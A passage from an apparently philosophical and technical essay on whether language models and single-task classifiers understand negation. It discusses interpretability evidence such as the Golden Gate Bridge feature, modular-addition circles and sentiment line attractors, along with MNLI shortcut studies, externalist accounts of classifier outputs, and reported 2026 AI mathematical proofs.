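We could test whether a model uses the same skill to explain a rule and to apply it by changing the rule. Suppose we tell a model about an invented dialect in which a second "not" strengthens the first instead of cancelling it, so that "not not good" means "terrible". A model that understands the rule should explain why a review containing "not not good" is unfavourable, label new reviews accordingly, and return to ordinary English when we ask it to. If a model's explanations change but its labels don't, it has separate skills for explaining the rule and applying it.

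### Structure, reference and use

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what understanding is. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that whether chatbots truly understand language depends entirely on the criteria used, and suggests that they may understand it in their own way. Philosophers have offered three main kinds of criteria, and "the model understands negation" means something different under each.

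If understanding requires the right internal structures, a model must be able to represent a statement and its denial, and to combine "not" with whatever it applies to. Poulis and colleagues found evidence of this in the middle layers, where they could read the truth of negated sentences. Good behaviour alone would not be enough, and a model might have the right structures but still do badly because of how we worded the question.

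If understanding requires reference to the world, a model must be able to tell what would make a sentence true. Given a photograph of a closed door, it should agree that "the door is not open" is true. A model trained only on text can't pass this test directly, but one that also receives images can. If images, sounds and sensor readings are enough to connect words to the world, the octopus in the thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, could meet the requirement by gaining those inputs, without having a different kind of mind.

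The third option is that understanding consists in using language reliably. For example, a model should infer that a film described as "hardly a triumph" disappointed the reviewer, and should object if someone calls the review favourable. On this account, understanding requires nothing beyond such abilities. *Large language models have learned to use language* takes a similar view, arguing that if a model uses language well enough to pass the Turing test but violates a linguist's theory of grammar, this casts serious doubt on the theory. The account makes understanding easy to test in principle, though people rarely agree on which tests would be enough. It also has difficulty with Block's machine, which would use language as reliably as anyone for an hour.

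We needn't choose one of these requirements for every word. "Not" doesn't name anything in the world, so lacking contact with it matters less for understanding negation than for understanding "door" or "bear". For the doorman, reference and appropriate action matter a lot. For any of these words, we would lose confidence in someone's understanding if we learned they had memorised the answers, which suggests that most of us care somewhat about internal structure.

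### Bridges, boards and circles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) develop the structural idea into an account of three grades of understanding. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. Each grade involves a different kind of connection, and they cite evidence from inside a network for each.

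The lowest grade, conceptual understanding, connects different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in its activations, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It becomes active for text in several languages that names the bridge or describes it without naming it, and for pictures of it. It responds most strongly only to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general. The feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

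State-of-the-world understanding connects one thing with another, as in the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments that locate recall of such facts mainly in particular layers, which respond to an active feature by adding information associated with it. Their example of tracking a changing situation is Othello-GPT, which updates an internal representation of the board as the game proceeds. The network seemed to rely on this representation less towards the end of a game, though, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left.

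The highest grade, principled understanding, connects many facts through one rule. The main evidence is the small network, mentioned earlier, that first memorised sums and then learned modular addition. It worked with the numbers 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Nobody gave it that rule. When researchers examined the trained network, they found that it was treating each number as a position on a circle and adding two numbers by rotating from one position to another. To choose an answer, it in effect gives each candidate c a score:

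score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each value of k stands for a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but its neighbour 12 scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. A faster circle, such as k = 40, separates them by giving 12 a score of −0.61, but 30 then scores 0.994. If we add the scores from the two circles, 13 scores 2, 30 scores 1.58 and 12 scores 0.39. The network combined five circles, which was enough to make the right answer stand out every time.

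This is excellent evidence that the network had stopped relying on memory. It is less clear that the network understands addition. A pocket calculator also applies a compact rule to numbers that nobody has entered before, and Searle held that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing". The network did discover its rule, as Beckmann and Queloz could point out, whereas engineers build the calculator's rule in. But understanding doesn't require discovery, since a child who learns addition from a teacher can understand it just as well as one who works it out alone. The network can only take two numbers and produce a third, while the child can also use the rule to work out what day it will be in ten days, explain why the answer wraps around, and notice when somebody else has got it wrong.

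Cappelen and Dever have a more general objection to looking for understanding inside networks. They remark that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show the person was thinking about Argentina. They also think a system can follow a rule without containing it. For example, someone might speak using crude shortcuts that other people have corrected over the years until the results were grammatical. These are good reasons not to treat a diagram of a network as proof of understanding. But the Argentina example doesn't count against the bridge feature, because researchers also changed that feature and saw a related change in what the model wrote.

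Large models raise a different difficulty because they rely on what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one mechanism that puts the total at about 92 with others that work out its last digits. To say which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that leads from the name to basketball. Memorised text, rough shortcuts and general rules operate at the same time, and a shortcut can override a rule. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly identifies whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but models still reject valid arguments more often when the premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". People do this too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing a shortcut and overriding it. They conclude that even when a model succeeds across a wide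 range of cases, we can't tell from its behaviour whether a general principle or many shortcuts produced that success.

### Proofs of open problems

The results AI systems produced in 2026 are a reason to re-examine that last conclusion. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows for large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI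 Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that many researchers had expected 2.

These results undermine several older arguments. Nobody had written down a solution to any of these problems, so the systems weren't just repeating or rearranging what others had written, as people used to infer from models' sillier mistakes. In the last case, a system that followed expert opinion would have aimed for the wrong answer. The text doesn't merely look like a proof, since a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Trying steps at random until the checker accepts them isn't a serious explanation, because there are far too many possibilities, which is also why nobody could build Block's machine. Something in these systems has to favour promising steps. In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz reported that language models typically struggled to discover a new rule while working on an unfamiliar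 problem, but that is now out of date as a general claim.

Even before these proofs, it was a mistake to infer from occasional failures that a model has no mind. Cappelen and Dever call this the performance–existence fallacy and point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up all the time. Failures still count against particular claims. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it couldn't answer correctly. This is a reason to want more than one correct answer before saying that the model knows a particular fact, but no reason to conclude that it understands nothing. Similarly, if a model misreads "hardly a triumph", its ability to prove a great theorem doesn't support the claim that it understands that phrase.

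The proofs don't affect Searle's argument, which already assumes perfect behaviour. A mathematician's proof in Chinese would be one more string of symbols for him to pass out of the room. The proofs also provide little evidence about whether models grasp what words refer to, because contact with physical objects such as bears and doors matters least in pure mathematics.

If 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, it would also be hard to say what understood it. Perhaps each agent understood a small part and none understood the whole. A supporter of the systems reply can say that the group as a whole understood it. But human research teams sometimes produce results that no member fully understands, and we don't usually conclude that an extra mind understands them. In any case, having a correct proof is not enough for understanding, since a person can submit one that an AI wrote and understand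 none of it.

Mathematicians can test whether a colleague understands a proof, and we can use the same tests on a model. We can ask it which steps of the Navier–Stokes proof would fail without the outside force, put a false step into a copy and see whether the model finds it, or ask for the main idea in a form that would help with a different equation. The questions have to be new, so that the model can't find the answers in existing writing about the proof. Good answers would give more evidence of understanding than the proof itself does, because the checker that accepted every step of the proof can't answer any of these questions.

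## Judging models trained on a single classification task

A network that only labels film reviews can't explain its answer or apply the same idea to a different problem, so we can't test its understanding as we would a mathematician's. But its task is simple enough that researchers can trace most of the computation from the first word of a review to the label. They can then compare the claim "the classifier thinks the review is positive" with the mechanism it describes.

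### A running tally

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to label reviews from IMDB and Yelp, and single sentences from film reviews, as positive or negative. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. After each word, it calculates a new state, which is a list of numbers, from the previous state and the new word. After the last word, it multiplies the state by a set of output weights to get a score, and the sign of the score determines the label.

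In a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state, although its individual numbers look chaotic when plotted. The researchers then searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives no input. They found about 500, lying roughly along a line that pointed the same way as the output weights. A word like "great" pushed the state towards one end of the line and "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. Because the points on the line are almost stable, the state stays about where the last informative word left it. The researchers concluded that nearly all their networks worked mainly by "simply counting" positive and negative words.

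In this invented example, the review is "Superb acting and a lovely score, but the plot is dull", and words not shown have a value of zero.

| Word | Value | Tally | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 50% |
| superb | +1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| lovely | +1.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| dull | −1.2 | 1.3 | 79% |

In a real network, a word's effect fades a little with each further word. If the effect is multiplied by λ each time, λᵏ of it remains after k words. Along the slowest direction, effects lasted about 1,000 words, which corresponds to a λ of 0.999. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the first word would still have 84% of its effect at the end. In the next two directions, effects lasted about 100 words, so only 17% would remain.

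If the networks only kept a tally, they should do no better than a program that adds up fixed word values and ignores word order. On IMDB, such a program was right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four kinds of recurrent network. On Yelp, the best network was right 95.8% of the time and the program 93.4%, so the network made over a third fewer errors. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an undiscovered mechanism was handling phrases like "not bad". If "not" has a value of −0.4 and "bad" −1.6, a plain tally gives "not bad" a 12% chance of being positive.

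*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. The trained network again had a line of nearly stable states, and its state also had short-lived components that registered each of these two words. A network like this would score "bad" as +1.6 after "not", but it would also reverse "dull" in "not bad, just dull" and give that phrase a 94% chance of being positive. Reversing both words is correct in the artificial task but shows a poor grasp of English negation.

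The tally remains a standard account of how recurrent networks classify text. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) generalizes it to networks with N labels, which keep their evidence in N − 1 dimensions, so the line for two labels becomes a triangle for three.

### Whether it thinks the review is positive so far

The description "it thinks the review is positive so far" has some merit. The network has a state after every word, and if we stop it after "lovely", that state already favours "positive". The state also easily passes the tests for information and use. If half the reviews are favourable, an accuracy of 87% means that the final state carries at least 0.44 bits about the label. The output weights turn the state's position on the line directly into the score, so we don't need an experiment to show that the network uses this information.

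However, the sentence is a worse prediction than "its tally is 2.5", because it is equally true of a network whose tally is 0.2. When the network processes the word "dull", a tally of 2.5 falls to 1.3 and the label stays positive, while a tally of 0.2 falls to −1.0 and the label changes.

A defender could talk about degrees of belief instead. Suppose "superb" is 4.5 times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones. Someone who reads it should multiply the odds that the review is favourable by 4.5, which is the same as adding 1.5 to the logarithm of the odds. If each word were independent evidence, a perfectly rational reader would therefore keep exactly the tally in our table. "The model is 79% confident that the review is favourable" and "the model's tally is 1.3" are the same statement in different units. Describing the model as confident is therefore legitimate, but it adds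 no predictions to those we can already make from the tally.

The two descriptions predict different labels when a review's words are misleading. Take the review "My sister called it superb and lovely. I fell asleep." If the network thought about what the reviewer meant, we would expect "negative". If it keeps a tally and "asleep" counts for −0.6, the total is 1.9 and the label is "positive" with a probability of 87%. For a network that works as Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe, we should expect "positive". For the belief description to predict this, we would have to add that the network believes every word expresses the reviewer's own view, whoever said it, which is a roundabout description of the tally.

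We also can't check whether the state would guide different actions when the goal changes, because the network has only one task. The state does too little to count as a belief by the standards we used for larger models. McCarthy would probably attribute a belief to the network anyway, as he did to the thermostat, and doing so is harmless shorthand for someone who doesn't know the word values.

The network is wrong about the sister's review if its state is about the reviewer's opinion, but not if the state is about the words, since the review does contain more praise than complaint. As with the surgeon state, the history of training supports the view that the state is about the opinion, because "superb" got its positive value from reviews that were mostly favourable. But to predict which reviews the network will get wrong, we need to know that it tracks opinions through the words.

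### Who paid the doctor

Judging whether one sentence follows from another seems to require more understanding than judging whether a review is favourable. A network receives a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither. MNLI, a widely used collection for this task, has 392,702 training examples, with hypotheses written by paid annotators.

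A network might do well on MNLI by using shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed three, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

- Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
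- The hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs and tested four networks trained on MNLI. The shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of the pairs. On that half, random guessing between "entailment" and "not entailment" would be right 50% of the time.

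| Network | MNLI | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% mean the networks consistently gave the wrong answer. On the other half of the pairs, where the shortcuts work, the networks scored between 93% and 100%. People recruited online were right 76% of the time, so the pairs were harder than usual. But they made about as many mistakes on one half as on the other, so they weren't using these shortcuts.

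The training data explain much of this. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fitted the first shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so the shortcut was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, and a network could handle those with another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

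BERT probably had the information it needed, since, as we saw, it uses the grammatical subject to choose between "is" and "are". Yet it misjudged every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues think training on MNLI left BERT's information about subjects intact but did little to make it use that information when judging entailment.

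BERT treated a sentence as entailing anything built from its words. This was a fixed habit rather than an assumption in our sense, because BERT kept doing it even when the word order showed that there was no entailment, and changing it took more training. When the researchers added 30,000 examples like those in their test to the training data, BERT got nearly everything right. They then left some types of sentence out of the added examples to see whether it had learned a general lesson. On one omitted type, where the premise contains a relative clause, its accuracy still rose from 18% to 84%. But when they left out passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned another shortcut from the remaining passives, that a passive premise never entails anything.

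### Elms, trees and "not"

A network can fail a test like this and still be able to learn a better method. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked for such a method in BERT, using sentence pairs that differ in a single word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

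BERT, trained on the SNLI sentence pairs, classified 94.4% of the test pairs without "not" correctly, but only 2.2% of those with it. Its answers seemed to reflect how flowers and plants are related but not the negation. It had little chance to learn the effect of negation from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. But adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, to the training data made almost no difference.

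The researchers then trained BERT further on negated pairs and tested it on others that used different words. It might train on sentences about trees and fish, for example, and be tested on sentences about dogs and buildings. Its accuracy rose to 90.0%, and its score on ordinary SNLI examples hardly changed. BERT couldn't have achieved this result by memorising a list of word pairs, because the words in the test had never appeared with "not" in this training.

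The task can be solved by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". To find out whether BERT worked this way, Geiger and colleagues first trained probes at 36 places in the network. The probes could detect the relation almost everywhere, so they didn't show where BERT used it. The researchers then chose the most promising place and swapped its activation states between examples. Suppose one pair goes from a specific word to a general one, such as "elms" to "trees", and another goes from general to specific. If the state stores the relation, swapping it between these examples should reverse BERT's answer. Swapping it between pairs with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged.

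Geiger and colleagues made about seven million swaps, one for every pair of the 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. By chance, we would expect far fewer than one group larger than 20. So BERT did use something like the simple method, but the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples, and its words are closely related in meaning. They note that they fully tested only one of the 36 places and that larger groups may exist.

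These results show that the classifier has learned to reverse certain inferences when a sentence contains "not", and for some words we know which state it uses to do so. Saying that it "understands negation" would overstate the results, which don't show how it would handle "hardly".

### Three ways to make a classifier

These experiments used different kinds of network, and the kind affects what we can infer from a success or failure. Lenci (2023) explains in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* that developers used to train a separate model from scratch for each task. Later they started with a model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, and adapted it by training it on labelled examples or by giving it instructions.

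The review networks were of the first kind, trained only on labels. Such training pushes a network to learn about films only what helps it separate positive reviews from negative ones.

BERT is a language model that was pretrained on ordinary text before researchers trained it further on labels. Geiger and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by training two versions of BERT, one pretrained and one not, on the negated pairs alone. The pretrained version scored 96.7% on new words and the other scored 62.3%, so most of what BERT knew about dogs and animals came from ordinary text. When such a model fails, it may still contain the relevant knowledge without the classifier using it. BERT still fails when trained in the ordinary way. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on pairs designed to defeat the first shortcut, and the best repair raised the second score to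 54.3%. More recent models can also learn to rely on shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen, trained on a small part of MNLI, scored 39.2% and 45.1% on pairs where the shortcuts fail. A new training method raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is still about as good as guessing.

The third kind is a general model that we ask for a label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of these by deleting words that a human reader would need. They measured how much of a model's success survived:

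R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, normally scored 88.9% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. Without any nouns, its accuracy was about 68% (R = 63). The models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their success on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators had tried to fool strong models.

The models might have seen MNLI during training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns deleted, all eight models did better on the pairs that imitated MNLI. When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the seven models they tested did better on the other pairs.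 The models therefore use these cues when they are available. But with no words deleted, they answered 93% to 98% of the pairs that avoided the cues correctly, so the models don't depend on the cues. The new pairs were fairly easy, and most had been checked by one volunteer, but these results are still very different from BERT's in 2019.

A high score on MNLI is weak evidence of understanding. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on MNLI's labels, scored 87.8% on MNLI, while Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 71.8% on a sample of it. On ANLI, Grok scored 77.9% and a larger RoBERTa, trained partly on ANLI, scored 56.1%. RoBERTa had learned how MNLI's annotators tend to label sentences, which helped less on ANLI.

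We can also ask a general model who paid the doctor, or have it draw up a receipt. A belief about the payment would help explain many of its responses, including the label, so the tests of belief and understanding apply in full to the general model. For the other two kinds of model, we may have only the label.

### Whether labels involve meaning at all

Some philosophers would say that these experiments are beside the point. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, hold that classification has "nothing at all to do with semantics" and is a traditional statistical task in which an algorithm adjusts numbers until the errors are small. They were replying to the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who had criticised their earlier paper, *Making AI meaningful again* (2019).

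As they describe his position, Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how words and sentences relate in valid inferences, from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world. He thinks machines can have the first and can learn the second with the help of sensors, and that anything with semantics has some understanding.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that sentences have meaning because people intend something by them. Once somebody writes a sentence down, only traces of the intention remain, in the arrangement of the symbols, and a machine can model only this arrangement. A human reader has to put the meaning back. They compare calling the arrangement "inferential semantics" to defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down to prove that you can fly. They also point out that nobody credits a theorem-proving program with understanding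 its formulas, although its inferences are valid.

The review network fits Landgrebe and Smith's description well. It receives numbers in place of words, and someone who knew no English could train it on reviews that were already labelled. However, the people who labelled the reviews understood them, and information about opinions enters the network through their labels. Landgrebe and Smith could accept this and still deny that the network attaches any meaning to that information.

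The two sides define semantics differently, and the experiments matter only under Søgaard's definition. By that definition, the review network has almost no semantics, since it relates words to a label but hardly to one another. BERT had some when it could relate flowers to plants, and more once it could reverse the relation after "not". By Landgrebe and Smith's definition, no machine has semantics, whatever researchers find inside it. Their claim that inference is exclusively human is hard to accept after the computer-checked proofs of 2026, unless they mean that only a being with intentions can infer anything, which would settle the matter by definition, as they accuse Søgaard of doing.

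But the theorem prover, like the pocket calculator, is a good objection to inferring understanding from semantics. Søgaard himself, in a talk in Danish, denied that Watt's governor understands anything, because it perhaps has a model but not a "world model". The same seems true of a network that tracks one number.

### Credit scores and the reasons for them

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue that a classifier's output can be about something even if the classifier understands nothing. One of their examples is a network that gives people credit scores. They are externalists, meaning they think that what a word or state is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker or system. On this view, a score can be about an applicant's credit risk because of where the network came from and how people use it, even if we couldn't work that out by examining the network itself.

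We can see the attraction of this view by imagining two banks that happen to train networks on identical tables of numbers. In the first bank's table, a 1 means that the customer failed to repay, and in the second's, that a loan officer refused the application. The trained networks are identical, and both give a new applicant a score of 0.3, but the two scores are about different things, which nobody could discover by inspecting the networks. The first bank's score is about repayment, so it is inaccurate if 600 out of 1,000 such customers default. The second bank's score is about refusals, so it may be perfectly accurate even if the loan officers were prejudiced.

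In a set of film reviews, the meaning of the label "positive" depends on who supplied it. Labels based on the stars each reviewer awarded record the reviewer's opinion, while labels from other people who read the reviews record how the reviews struck them. In the second case, a sarcastic review that every reader took as praise would be correctly labelled "positive". We should therefore find out who supplied the labels before saying that a classifier got a review wrong.

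The book also presents the opposing view through an imaginary engineer called Alfred, who thinks it is just loose talk to say that COMPAS, a program used in American courts, "says" that a defendant is high risk. Alfred is right that we can say this without crediting the program with a belief, as we do with a fuel gauge. But courts and banks act on the outputs of such programs, so it matters what the outputs are about, and the engineers may know no more about that than anyone else.

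Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can often explain an automated decision, such as the refusal of a loan, in terms of beliefs and desires. We explain a judge's lenient sentence this way when we say that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to help them reform. We don't ask for a description of the judge's brain, which is at least as hard to understand as a neural network. Zerilli thinks that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it tracks what the system does. He accepts that some cases call for a deeper explanation.

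The second condition matters most. Suppose the bank says that its system refused a loan because it believed the applicant's income was too low. We can raise the income on the form and see whether the answer changes. If raising the income doesn't change the answer but changing the postcode does, the explanation is false, however reasonable it sounds. We should also test unusual applications, since an explanation can match a system's answers on ordinary cases and fail on others. The explanation "BERT works out what follows from the premise" failed in this way.

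Zerilli's argument is about networks too complicated for anyone to follow, but our toy review classifier is simple enough that we can list its word values and repeat the calculation by hand. If someone asks why it labelled the sister's review "positive", we should tell them that "superb" and "lovely" outweighed "asleep". Explaining the label by what the classifier believed would leave that out, and it is the one fact that shows the decision was unjustified.

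### Orbits without gravity

A model trained on one task may also fail to learn things that we would expect any competent system to know. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using networks that predict sequences of a single type. These networks are as specialised as classifiers, though they aren't classifiers in the ordinary sense. One of them, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

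An astronomer who could predict orbits this well might use Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further to predict the forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense and omits the distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas, all wrong. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a model that had direct access to the masses and relative positions.

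The researchers also ran the test on Othello, giving every board position a random label of 0 or 1, training a network on a few examples, and checking how it labelled the rest. If a network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without that training did just as well on the first (0.71) and better on the second (0.84). The networks trained to predict legal moves tended to give different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves.

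This doesn't contradict the experiments in which changing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves. A network can use a state for the task it learned without drawing on it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks often recovered just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal, which was all their training had rewarded.

The failure with gravity also depends on the training setup. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a similar network, given a long series of past positions, predicts the next one by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did. When the researchers let it use only the last two positions, it calculated forces internally instead, because two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to predict the next one using the law of gravity.

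We could run the same kind of test on the review network by training it further, on a few examples, to classify whether the reviewer liked the acting. "Superb acting, dull plot" and "Dull acting, superb plot" both produce a tally of +0.3, so the tally can't help the network distinguish them. Anyone who had understood the two reviews could tell at once which reviewer liked the acting.
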